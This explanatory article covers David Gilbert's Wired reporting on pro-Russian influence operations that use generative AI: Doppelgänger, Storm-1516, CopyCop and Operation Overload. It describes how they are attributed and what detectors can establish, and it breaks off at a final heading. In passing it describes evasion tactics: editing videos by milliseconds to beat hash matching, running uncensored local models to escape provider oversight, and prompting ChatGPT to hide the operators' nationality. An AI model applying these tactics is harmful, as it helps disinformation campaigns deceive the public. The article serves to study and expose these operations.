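# David Gilbert's reporting on Russian influence operations that use generative AI

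## David Gilbert's work and the operations he covers

David Gilbert covers disinformation and online extremism for Wired, an American technology magazine. His work includes reporting on pro-Russian influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Several of the operations Wired has covered use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It remains unclear how much the software has changed the way these operations work and how many people their output reaches.

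Gilbert came to Wired from Vice, where he had worked since September 2016. Wired hired him to cover extremism and disinformation, according to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalism. Before Vice, he was European technology editor and UK tech editor at the International Business Times, and news editor at TrustedReviews. He was at Wired by 12 October 2023, when he appeared as one of its reporters on WNYC's *Disinformation on Israel-Hamas War* (2023), a New York public radio segment about false reports spreading on X.

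Gilbert works from Ireland, but most of his subjects are American. Beck Bamberger, who interviewed him for the OnePitch (2025) podcast, wrote in her summary that covering American politics from there has both advantages and challenges. In his other appearances on WNYC, he discussed conspiracy theories about Boeing in March 2024 and the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump that July. Columbia Journalism Review lists him among the writers of Wired's article on Elon Musk's "digital coup", about his role in the US government. Russian operations are therefore one of several subjects he covers, and he seems to approach them mainly from the perspective of the American public they target.

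### His views on AI and false information

Jane Coaston interviewed Gilbert in July 2025 for Crooked Media's *How AI Is Weaponizing Voicemail*. Someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just contacted at least five high-ranking officials, partly through AI-generated voicemails. Gilbert said he was "very unsurprised" and that such impersonation probably happens far more often than the public learns.

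His main technical point concerned voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a real person's voice, which he called "probably the part of AI that works the best". He said that cloning a voice takes only a couple of seconds of recorded speech and that many detection tools cannot tell the copy from the original. He said it also succeeds because years of scams have taught people to doubt text messages, while a voicemail in a familiar voice still feels personal. He described the apps as free and plentiful, and said that their safeguards against cloning famous people, if they have any, are often just a checkbox. He gave these judgements in conversation and cited no test of the detectors, so they are better evidence of how he understands the problem than of how often detection fails.

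Gilbert was pessimistic about regulation. He told Coaston that he had spent a decade watching American governments at every level fail to regulate Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, and he doubted that they would do better with AI companies whose leaders had influence with Trump. He also thought that rivalry between the United States and China discourages both from restricting the technology. He thought the European Union was probably furthest ahead and might impose some rules. This somewhat understated the EU's progress, since its AI Act had entered into force in August 2024.

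Gilbert advised ordinary people to slow down. Someone who gets an urgent message should take ten to thirty seconds and call the supposed sender back, he said, and he liked Coaston's idea of a private phrase that only two partners know. He gives the same advice about sharing posts on social media. It suits the voicemail better, because a person can call a relative but has no equally quick way to check a video with a news organisation's logo.

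Gilbert discussed AI and breaking news in a 2025 episode of The AI Download, a podcast hosted by Shira Lazar. Her list of topics included fact-checking errors by Grok, the chatbot built into X, during protests in Los Angeles, as well as changes to social media algorithms and what users can do before they share something. The stronger claims in her notes, such as that platforms are failing, are in her words. WIRED's own coverage of the protests is more reliable. In WIRED's *The Chatbot Disinfo Inflaming the L.A. Protests* (2025), the journalists Leah Feiger and Zoë Schiffer discussed wrong and at times inflammatory answers from both Grok and ChatGPT. This problem differs from a Russian campaign because a chatbot can mislead its users during a crisis without anyone planning it.

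### His articles on Russian operations

Two of Gilbert's articles mark out the range of the Russian material:

- 6 December 2023: fake quotes from Taylor Swift and other celebrities, used as propaganda against Ukraine.
- 21 October 2024: a Russian group's apparent role in false sexual abuse claims against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president.

Wired has also covered an invented story, spread in July 2024, about a Bugatti bought for Ukraine's first lady. In 2025, it covered the campaign known as Operation Overload.

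The celebrity quotes came from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation active since 2022. Its operators added invented quotes that backed Russia or criticised Ukraine to existing photographs of celebrities, including Beyoncé, Oprah Winfrey, Justin Bieber, Shakira and Cristiano Ronaldo, and ran them as advertisements on Facebook and X. Gilbert discussed the campaign on the WIRED podcast episode *Taylor Swift’s Pro-Russia Doppelganger*. The episode's producers credited him with observing that the group had worked in plain sight for over a year, buying targeted ads and using bots and fake Facebook pages. This method does not require generative AI, so the case is a useful baseline for the later ones.

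Fabricated video had a larger part by the time of the Walz article. On 5 October 2024, a man calling himself Rick appeared on an internet show devoted to QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and accused Walz of abusing him at the Minnesota high school where Walz once taught. Rick claimed to have been an exchange student from Kazakhstan, but the State Department said no Kazakh student attended the school between 2000 and 2020. Anonymous accounts on X then posted screenshots of a supposed email from another victim. A deepfake followed, an AI-made video in which a former student seemed to accuse Walz. On 19 October, more than 100 websites published the material at the same time.

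Gilbert reported two days later that researchers had linked the campaign to a group they call Storm-1516. Meduza's *How Russian propaganda and ordinary Americans build ‘bespoke realities’* (2024) quotes his description of the group as having "a long history of posting fake whistleblower videos". In October 2026 the research company Graphika reported that Storm-1516 had made deepfakes accusing James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, of sexually assaulting a student, a smear nearly identical to the one about Walz.

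### Four operations and their names

Each research team chooses its own names for the influence operations it finds, since no authority assigns them. A team often picks a name before it knows that another is studying the same activity. Microsoft gives emerging groups the prefix "Storm" and a four-digit number, as in Storm-1516. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, chose "Doppelgänger" in September 2022 for an operation that copies real websites, while the French agency Viginum investigated much of the same activity as "RRN", after one of the fake news sites involved. Two labels may also overlap only partly, because one team follows accounts on X while another follows web domains.

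Microsoft tracks Operation Overload as Storm-1679, and other researchers call it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. The campaign impersonates news organisations and experts, then sends its own fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. According to the Social Science Research Council's event notice *Operation Overload* (2025), the campaign was first documented in June 2024, and a June 2025 study examined its later move to new platforms and AI tools. Its targets change with the political calendar. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found in *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* that more than a quarter of the posts it collected in one period of 2025 concerned Moldova, which had a parliamentary election due that September.

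Doppelgänger also impersonates the press, but it usually copies whole websites. Its operators have built imitations of Der Spiegel, Le Parisien, Fox News and The Washington Post, filled them with invented articles, and used bots to spread the links. The sites target ordinary readers who do not look closely at the web address.

CopyCop is a network of fake news sites that uses AI to rewrite real news stories with a political slant. Researchers connect it to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. Meduza mentions DC Weekly, Chicago Chronicle and Atlanta Observer among the sites attributed to him. Their names sound like those of real local newspapers.

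Storm-1516 typically introduces an invented scandal through a video of a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist, played by a paid actor or generated with AI. It then passes the story through sites and accounts that appear unconnected. Researchers at Clemson University discovered the operation in 2023 and described an early case in *Infektion Evolution* (2023). From 4 October that year, a story circulated that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. Many who spread it suggested that the money came from Western aid. One X account got ten thousand reposts and a million views with the story, and a Russian-language TikTok post passed 1.5 million views.

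Some of the false stories reached elected politicians. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Storm-1516* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene and J. D. Vance, both then Republican members of Congress, repeated one about yachts bought for President Zelensky.

CopyCop and Storm-1516 are easy to confuse because they cooperate. Storm-1516 invents scandals, and Dougan's sites publish them as news. The hundred or so websites that carried the Walz allegations were his. The Bugatti story spread in a similar way. A BBC investigation, summarised in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia-based disinformation network linked to fake story about Zelenska's Bugatti purchase*, found that a network of Russia-based sites posing as American newspapers was behind it. Other networks were also active that summer. Columbia Journalism Review's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* found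 two separate sets of pro-Russian sites growing quickly before the British and French votes of July 2024.

### How researchers attribute an operation to Russia

Attribution involves two separate claims. The first is that a video or website belongs to a known operation, which outsiders can often establish from public material. They look for the same accounts posting first, the same websites publishing at the same moment, or the same props and people. In an unusually clear example, Storm-1516 released a video in October 2023 in which a masked "Hamas militant" thanked Zelensky for weapons. What seemed to be the same man, in the same outfit and against the same background, threatened the Paris Olympics in another video before the Games the following summer. Some of the people who do this work are anonymous, including the group interviewed in The Record's *Antibot4Navalny*.

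The second claim is that a state directs or pays for the operation. Public posts rarely prove this, but governments can gather better evidence, for example by seizing domains and demanding account records. In an unusually specific official attribution, the US Justice Department announced on 9 July 2024 that it had disrupted a bot farm (a large set of automated fake accounts) that used generative AI to spread disinformation. GZERO Media's *Old MacDonald had a Russian bot farm* reports that the department seized two domains, examined about 1,000 accounts on X, and traced the effort to an editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, working with the Kremlin's approval.

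The evidence of Russia's involvement in Operation Overload is weaker. Researchers have had to infer it, as Oremus and Jiménez reported for The Washington Post. "Pro-Russian" is therefore the safer label, since it describes what the content favours and leaves open who directs the operation.

Researchers and governments trace Doppelgänger to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT company, but WIRED cited information shared exclusively with the magazine that linked the celebrity campaign to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Both attributions may be true, because an intelligence agency can use a contractor, but outsiders cannot check the GRU link as directly as they can compare two videos.

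In 2025 a fake video with Wired's branding claimed that more than 800,000 Ukrainian bot accounts had flooded YouTube with comments about the February meeting between Zelensky and Trump. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, searched Wired's sites, found no such report, and concluded that someone had most likely made the video with AI tools. Operation Overload is known for impersonating news outlets, but others can use the same method, so a firm attribution would need shared accounts or other evidence linking the video to the operation.

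The Walz case had both kinds of evidence within a week. Gilbert's sources tied the campaign to Storm-1516. Two days after his article, Catherine Belton of The Washington Post reported on documents connecting Dougan to Russian intelligence. In Meduza's summary, the connections included a server that the GRU had helped to provide and an AI generator for making fake videos. Far more came out in November 2026, when hackers published the contents of Dougan's computer, including his emails and his prompts to AI chatbots. According to the files, he had grown tired of his Russian employers and in February 2026 had begun building sites that promote Chinese propaganda, while still living in Russia. So even a well-documented link between Dougan and a website is no longer enough to show that the site is run for Moscow.

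## The 2024 cases: an altered Biden video and AI-written news sites

### The "Bye Bye Biden" video

In May 2024 a music video called "Bye Bye Biden" began to spread on X. It showed Joe Biden, then running for re-election, as a senile man in a wheelchair and a nappy, and it also mocked Donald Trump. Actors played the two candidates, and the video's makers used AI to give them the politicians' features. Wired linked the video to Doppelgänger, according to a summary of its article by the Philippine news site Rappler.

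Wired cited an analysis by TrueMedia, an American non-profit that worked to detect political deepfakes. TrueMedia had 100% confidence that AI had generated the audio and 78% that AI had altered the faces. These scores only show how strongly a detector reacts to a file, so even 100% does not rule out a mistake. According to Detector Media's *How Russian propaganda created and distributed a manipulative video of Joe Biden*, Wired also noticed that the characters' lips did not always match the words.

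Much of the production was conventional. Voice of America's *Russia-tailed AI-generated deepfake videos target US presidential elections, NATO* traced the song to Russia and found that several of the actors live in Moscow. One of them, Alisa Valikova, told the Russian news site Agents.Media that the video was filmed there. It copies the style of Little Big, a Russian band that left the country after opposing the invasion of Ukraine, and its singer may be a deepfake of the band's frontman. Voice of America could not establish who ordered the video. Doppelgänger's accounts promoted it only after a pro-Kremlin blogger had, so their promotion is weak evidence of who made it.

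Antibot4Navalny, the anonymous group that tracks Russian bots, counted 4,000 posts promoting the video from 21 May and 25,000 accounts in the network behind the campaign. Most of the accounts presumably reposted or replied, since they far outnumbered the posts. Rappler reported that the campaign reached 6.5 million users and that 5 million saw the video, though bots may have inflated both figures.

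The operators also trimmed and edited the video so that copies differed by milliseconds, which no viewer would notice but an automated check might. Platforms can recognise a known video by its hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, as Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains, so cutting a fraction of a second is enough to prevent a match. A perceptual hash measures how similar two videos look, so it would probably still match copies with such a small cut. Antibot4Navalny thought that abuse-protection systems would "likely" treat the copies as separate videos, but this was an inference because outsiders cannot see which checks X runs.

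In early 2025, less than a month before Germany's election, Doppelgänger's bots promoted a second song in the same style, with deepfakes of Biden, Olaf Scholz and Emmanuel Macron and a call to lift sanctions on Russia. Antibot4Navalny told The Insider (*Kremlin-run bot network Doppelgänger spreads AI-generated Little Big-style video*, 2025) that the bots posted it in at least eight languages and prioritized it over everything else they were promoting.

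### How the Bugatti story travelled

The website Vérité Cachée ("Hidden Truth") was created on 22 June 2024, less than two weeks after Macron called a snap election in France. On 1 July, the site started the false story that Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had bought a Bugatti Tourbillon for €4.5 million during a visit to Paris.

The article came with an invoice and a video. The invoice misspelled the Paris suburb of Neuilly-sur-Seine and named no currency. In the video, a supposed salesman called Jacques Bertin welcomed the Zelenskys to the "Bugatti family". DW's *Fact check* (2024) traced the video to an Instagram account that had since disappeared, and found no other sign of Bertin online. According to The Insider's *Russian propaganda fabricates French publication to falsely accuse Ukrainian First Lady*, face-recognition services found an 86% match between his face and a stock photograph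 titled "Young happy man", so someone may have used AI to animate the photograph.

Pro-Russian influencers spread the story on X, where one post by the commentator Jackson Hinkle got 6.5 million views. Thousands of other accounts repeated it in nearly identical words. On the same day, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported the purchase, citing Vérité Cachée. Dozens of websites posing as American local news then ran the story, and Voice of America found that most of them quoted RIA Novosti. An American reader would have seen a report sourced to a large news agency and had little reason to suspect that the agency's source was a new, anonymous website.

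The story also reached MSN, one of the world's most visited news sites. MSN syndicated a Jordanian outlet's article about it, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which investigated the fake sites with Columbia University's Tow Center, a journalism research centre. This step didn't require bots or AI, because news portals routinely republish their partners' work.

Bugatti, which normally says nothing about its customers, denied the sale. The dealership's owner filed a criminal complaint. RIA Novosti deleted its article on 2 July and left a note that the news "has been cancelled". Posts with the story had reached at least 12 million users on X, by the BBC's count.

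AI probably produced the witness and most of the website, while a person may have written the false story. The Insider ran the site's articles through several AI detectors, which classed every article as AI-generated except the one about the Bugatti. That article misspelled the car's name as "Turbillon", a mistake more typical of a person than of a chatbot. But DW suspected that AI had written that article too, and text detectors are too unreliable to establish who wrote it.

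The evidence about the other articles is much better. Many of their headlines began with the French for "Here is a short title for the article", which someone had evidently copied from a chatbot's reply. In *No, Ukraine’s first lady didn’t buy a $4 million luxury sports car*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Cercone (2024) reported that one article opened with a note that Republicans, Trump and Russia "are good" while Democrats, Biden and the war in Ukraine are bad. The note was probably a prompt (a user's instruction to an AI model), because researchers had already found very similar text on related sites. The Insider took it for an order from the writers' superiors.

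### Dougan's network of AI-written newspapers

Those related sites belong to the network around John Mark Dougan, which the security company Recorded Future named CopyCop. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the operators had a language model rewrite real articles from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and La Croix with a specified slant. Over 90 articles on one British-themed site still contained a request to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". The sites seemed to publish automatically, about once an hour. By March 2024 the network had uploaded more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on DC Weekly, its best-known site.

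Recorded Future published this on 9 May 2024. Between 10 and 12 May, CopyCop registered 120 new websites, according to its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. The new sites had more than 1,000 author profiles. Yet by early June, social media accounts had shared the sites' AI-written articles little or not at all.

A smaller number of articles spread, and people probably wrote those. One claimed in April 2024 that President Zelensky had bought Highgrove House from King Charles for £20 million, and a single post about it got over 250,000 views in a day. The AI-written articles seem to serve mainly to make the sites look like working newspapers, so that a reader who follows a link to an invented scandal finds it among sport, crime and national news.

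The network's early articles contained traces of OpenAI's models, but by 2025 its operators were probably running uncensored versions of Llama 3, a Meta model that anyone can download, on their own servers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) bases this on leaked text, a login page on servers tied to Dougan, and code visible in a television interview he gave. Dougan had complained that Western models were biased against Russian views. Running a model privately also prevents AI companies from seeing the prompts or closing the account.

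Private models can become worse at following instructions when their restrictions are removed. Recorded Future thinks this helps to explain why chatbot messages still appeared in published articles. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the network made the same mistake when it used OpenAI's models. The network kept growing despite these errors. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new CopyCop sites in 2025 by September, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

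Researchers disagree about how important Dougan is. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said in 2024 that he saw no evidence of Dougan doing more than "some web service", and thought it highly unlikely that Dougan wrote the stories or made the videos. Recorded Future, however, thinks Dougan very likely operates the websites and has prepared some of the false stories himself, although it attributes most of them to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation working under the direction of the GRU. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation based on Dougan's hacked messages, calls him a "cutout", or go-between, for the GRU. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government, and told the BBC that "for me it's a game" and "a little payback".

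### What changed when DC Weekly adopted AI

Leaked prompts prove that the network used AI, but they cannot show whether AI helped. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, could test this because DC Weekly switched to AI almost overnight. Until September 2023 the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From 20 September its articles had new wording but kept the facts, quotations and images of the originals. One article published that day included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

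The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of DC Weekly before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. This is a conservative estimate because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

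The range of subjects also widened. The researchers used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article covers a single topic, and it rises as the article spreads more evenly over many. The average rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics the researchers tried. This measures how much individual articles mix topics, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole became more varied.

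In a second test, a language model scored how well each article fitted a statement about a particular subject, such as "The text mentions guns".

| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The war between Israel and Hamas began that October, which could explain some of the change. But coverage of guns and crime still rose substantially after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted this mix of topics, since leaked text shows they had AI score articles for importance, apparently to help choose what to publish. Wack and colleagues say the shift may also have been an accident of the new method.

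To test persuasion, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine in an online survey, using ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and analysed 880 responses. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the website's credibility on five-point scales. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible in both periods.

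AI therefore let DC Weekly publish much more with no clear loss of quality. This result is limited, because the older articles were copied from partisan outlets already skilled at persuasion. The researchers also drew the articles at random from the site's general coverage of the war, so the experiment provides little evidence about invented scandals like the Bugatti purchase. And survey participants were given the articles to read, whereas few people may ever have opened most of DC Weekly's articles.

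### The Walz claims and Storm-1516's later growth

Storm-1516 relies more on a convincing accuser than on volume. In October 2024, Gilbert's sources tied the group to the smear against Tim Walz, which combined several accusations. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* distinguishes four of them. The supposed exchange student made his accusation in an interview with Dougan. An account called "Black Insurrectionist" posted screenshots of emails, and the man in the later video claimed to be Matthew Metro, a real former student. On 12 October, an X user suggested, without evidence, that Walz had behaved improperly on school trips to China.

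Linvill linked at least two of the claims directly to Storm-1516 and pointed to Dougan's interview and the Metro video as signs of its work. Researchers have not connected the other two to Russia. Some of the smear may therefore have come from Americans who joined in for their own reasons.

The day after Gilbert's article, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that "Russian influence actors created and amplified" the fabricated content (Axios, *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz*, 2024). This supported what his sources had said about Russian involvement. One post about the Metro video had more than five million views before it was deleted, according to We Are Iowa.

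The Metro video was one of the most widely seen fakes of the 2024 election. Many reports called it a deepfake, but it may not have involved AI. The real Metro said that he had never met Walz and that the man on screen had different teeth, hair and eyes. Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, asked two experts how the video was made. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University in Wellington thought it was probably a deepfake, because the rows of teeth merged in some frames and the eyebrows moved oddly. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, tested the voice, face and lip movements with detection models and found little sign of AI. He thought it more likely that a man had impersonated Metro.

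Storm-1516 has since become more active. In 2026 Bloomberg identified more than 190 stories the group had invented since August 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*. Over 40% of them targeted Ukraine, and another third concerned elections elsewhere. The most prolific account, an X user called Johnny Midnight with more than 630,000 followers, had posted almost 60 of the stories. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, but restored it a week later without explanation.

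In the first quarter of 2026 the group produced fakes at twice the rate of a year earlier, and by early April new ones appeared almost daily. Better AI tools may have helped, but Hungary and Armenia, both major targets, also had elections that spring and summer. There are still only hundreds of invented scandals, compared with tens of thousands of CopyCop filler articles.

Bloomberg also reported a Ukrainian intelligence claim that a GRU unit paid for the group's servers and AI tools, and that a GRU officer, Yury Khoroshenky, coordinates its work. The French agency Viginum corroborated links between the group and a suspected officer of that unit but could not confirm his direct involvement, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). Bloomberg expected more activity before the American midterms. By late October, NPR's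 *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) was describing fabricated claims about Democratic candidates and AI-manipulated videos of celebrities.

### A campaign that used ChatGPT

An AI company can read the prompts when an influence operation uses its service, whereas researchers studying CopyCop had to wait for a prompt to appear in an article by mistake. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the users hid their location with VPNs. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues to their nationality.

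The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies that led readers to the site, and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, but not to write the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles attributed to the experts and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Another article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests machine translation from Russian or a related language.

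Most of the posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI banned the accounts, and its investigation of the posts exposed the wider operation. But a ban can only remove the part of a campaign that relies on the provider. The Burke Institute's operators could keep their website and channels and write their posts with another model. CopyCop runs Llama models privately, so OpenAI has no account to ban.

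## Operation Overload in 2025: making and spreading fakes with AI tools

In July 2025, Gilbert reported for Wired on a study of Operation Overload, the pro-Russian campaign that sends its own fakes to fact-checkers. The Finnish company CheckFirst and the research organisation Reset Tech had published the study, their third on the campaign, in June. CheckFirst's summary, *An AI fuelled escalation of the Kremlin-linked propaganda effort* (2025), describes an "alarming surge" in false content, often generated with AI or deceptively edited.

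### How much the output grew

The researchers recorded nearly 600 different fakes from September 2024 onwards. For their first study, *Operation Overload* (2024), Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues had collected just over 250 in the nine months from August 2023 to April 2024. The later period can't have been much longer, because the new study came out in June, so output rose from about 28 fakes a month to 60 or more.

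Some of the increase may come from better searching. By 2025 the researchers had been following the campaign for over a year and knew which channels and accounts to watch. The number of emails grew even faster, from 221 to more than 700, but this is weaker evidence because the count depends on how many organisations pass their emails on, and many of them receive identical messages.

It is also hard to say how much of the growth is due to AI. Unlike DC Weekly, Operation Overload adopted the tools gradually, while also adding platforms and turning to new elections. AI probably helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

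### Making a fake

Most of the campaign's fakes impersonate real people or institutions. In 2024 the researchers found four main kinds: videos with the logos of real news outlets, photographs of graffiti, screenshots of invented articles, and counterfeit Instagram stories. Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech explained in CheckFirst's update that the operators added fake TikTok videos and fake magazine covers that summer. None of these formats requires AI. By June 2025 the operators had used the names, faces or logos of more than 180 people and institutions.

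AI made the biggest difference to the videos. ISD's *Stolen voices* examined 135 items from the first three months of 2025 that together imitated more than 80 organisations. Three-quarters of those organisations were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies. Many of the videos combined real footage with an AI-generated voice.

One such video circulated before Germany's federal election in February 2025. West Midlands Police, a British force, had published a recording of a special constable (a volunteer officer) talking about his work. The operators kept the first half, after which another voice takes over and tells viewers what "our information indicates". According to ISD's *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI media impersonation to target German election*, AI likely generated this second voice. Other videos in the set warned of terrorist attacks on voters and polling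 stations, including poisoned envelopes and bombings, or told foreigners not to travel to Germany. About 50 accounts on X spread the material. ISD found no evidence for any of the claims.

The operators needed little new material for this fake. The man, his uniform and the setting were real, and the first half gave viewers time to trust him before the message changed. It also contained enough speech to clone his voice, if that is what the operators did. A fact-checker can expose the fake by searching for a frame of the video, finding the police's original and comparing the two. An ordinary viewer who runs the same search might be reassured to find that the police did publish a video of this man, and stop before comparing them.

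The operators also use AI to make pictures. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that analyses disinformation, was one of the campaign's targets and studied 339 emails it had received. In *AI-powered Propaganda Operation "Overload"* (2025), its analysts judged that about 83% of the 106 images in these emails were manipulated to mislead, but that only 34% were fully or partly AI-generated.

Many of the other images used older methods, such as putting a false headline over an ordinary photograph. One showed a man with a blurred face, supposedly a Ukrainian who had lived with his mother's corpse for over a year to collect Polish benefits. The Guardian had reported a similar real case in September 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, but that man was Austrian.

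Debunk.org's figure may understate the campaign's overall use of AI, because some of the images were screenshots of videos, and a screenshot cannot show whether a voice was cloned.

Fake graffiti show most clearly how the tools changed. They were already a standard format in 2024, when a photograph of an insulting mural would be used to suggest that people in Paris or Berlin were turning against Ukraine. Editing a slogan convincingly onto a photo of a real wall takes some skill, but with an image generator an operator only has to describe the mural and wait seconds or minutes. Debunk.org's collection included a mural mocking President Macron and another with the words "STOP UKRAINE", and its software labelled both as AI-generated.

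### What a detector's score can establish

Debunk.org tested the images with MAAM, a media analysis platform still in development, which runs several detection algorithms on each file. When the software returned "uncertain", the analysts counted an image as "likely AI-generated" if its score was at least 55%. Two graffiti pictures were in this group. One, with an antisemitic slogan and the branding of the German newspaper Die Welt, scored 64%. The other, in which a fly swatter representing the United States beheads Zelensky, scored 68%.

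Like TrueMedia's scores for the Biden video, these percentages are not the probability that AI made the picture. Calculating that probability would require knowing how often the software gives similar scores to real photographs. The analysts also chose the 55% threshold themselves, and a different one would have changed the size of the group.

More useful evidence came from Debunk.org, which found no trace of the first picture in Die Welt's reporting, and from the Ukrainian organisation Detector Media, which established that the supposed artist had never made the second mural. These findings are good evidence that the pictures are fakes, but they don't show whether someone made the pictures with an image generator or with ordinary editing software.

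Detectors can also miss fakes, so a low AI score doesn't mean a picture is genuine. A third picture, which showed the Ukrainian coat of arms on a building with the word "UKROTTEN", had an AI score below 50%. But a separate forensic tool that highlights altered parts of an image showed that someone had digitally added the graffiti to a photograph of the building.

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of several operations including Overload, CopyCop and Doppelgänger, concludes that AI has increased the speed and scale of production while quality has stayed low. Researchers had once expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated. ISD found that Operation Overload's production methods had even become simpler by the second quarter of 2025. This makes sense if the operators care more about producing many fakes than a few that survive close inspection.

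### From Telegram to a fact-checker's inbox

In the sequence that Atanasova and colleagues described in 2024, a new fake appeared first on Russian-language Telegram channels. Kremlin-aligned websites published it next. Accounts on X then posted it in replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to verify it. Finally, the operators emailed links to the earlier posts.

By the time a journalist opened the email, the story could exist as a video, a photograph and a screenshot on several platforms. The researchers call this content amalgamation, which means spreading one false story in several forms and places so that it seems widely reported. For example, the picture of the "UKROTTEN" graffiti was presented as a still from the trailer for a Netflix documentary, so the graffiti and the documentary seemed to support each other, though neither existed.

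Telegram remained the main distribution centre in 2025. ISD left the posts there out of its study because they are mostly for Russian speakers. Atanasova and colleagues thought in 2024 that propaganda for Russian audiences was the campaign's primary purpose. If so, a fake BBC or Reuters video can partly serve that purpose even if nobody in the West watches it, by suggesting to Russians that Western media have lost patience with Ukraine.

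The other platforms have different uses:

- **X:** The operators hire networks of accounts to promote their posts. In November 2024, DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found that accounts reposting a fake video about American election fraud also routinely reposted cryptocurrency content. This suggests a service with several customers. Another post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts, an unlikely pattern for real readers.
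- **Bluesky:** The campaign uses invented media personalities on this smaller rival to X.
- **TikTok:** The operators arrived in late May 2025, with posts designed to attract as many views and reactions as possible.

ISD also found more than 60 accounts posing as journalists that spring, with apparently AI-generated portraits. Such portraits are useful because an investigator can trace a photograph taken from a real person back to its owner, but a generated face has no earlier copy to find.

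The researchers collected 221 emails for the first study. The senders posed as concerned citizens, and nearly all used Gmail addresses, which often combined a first name, a surname and a number. Subject lines included "Please check" and "Bedbug news". The emails linked most often to Telegram, with 175 links, followed by X with 53.

The senders worked from Monday to Friday and stopped for the main Western holidays. Atanasova and colleagues give the long Ascension weekend of 9 and 10 May 2024 as an example. But 9 May is also Victory Day, a public holiday in Russia, so this break does not show whether the senders were following Western or Russian holidays.

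### Why the operators write to fact-checkers

Operation Overload sought out fact-checkers, whom most people who spread false stories try to avoid. It approached more than 800 newsrooms, fact-checkers and other organisations on X alone. The researchers give two reasons: checking dozens of fakes uses up time that fact-checkers could spend on other stories, and a published correction repeats the false claim to an audience that the operators could not reach themselves.

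The best evidence for the second reason is a reply from one of the senders. In February 2024 a journalist at CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, answered an email with an assessment of the claims. The sender said they respected CORRECTIV's judgement, then asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". A sender who only wanted to waste the journalist's time would not have needed to ask this. The publication Indicator also sees the senders' eagerness for publication as support for this explanation.

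Fact-checkers often wrote about the fakes, as the operators wanted. Recorded Future (2024) cites CheckFirst's count of 250 fact-checks that mentioned the campaign's fakes, and calls the results of the first months a moderate success. The count is equal to about one article for every fake in the 2024 collection, although some fakes must have attracted several articles and others none.

The attempt to exhaust fact-checkers seems to have become less effective over time. According to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, the emails kept coming in 2025, with claims that, for example, Ukrainian soldiers' organs were going to Poland, but their effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe had diminished significantly. SEE Check credits greater awareness and better digital security. A team that recognises the format can identify a new email in seconds, even when AI speeds up production.

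CheckFirst and Reset Tech now advise journalists to explain the wider campaign whenever they mention one of its fakes.

### Stolen identities and hijacked accounts on Bluesky

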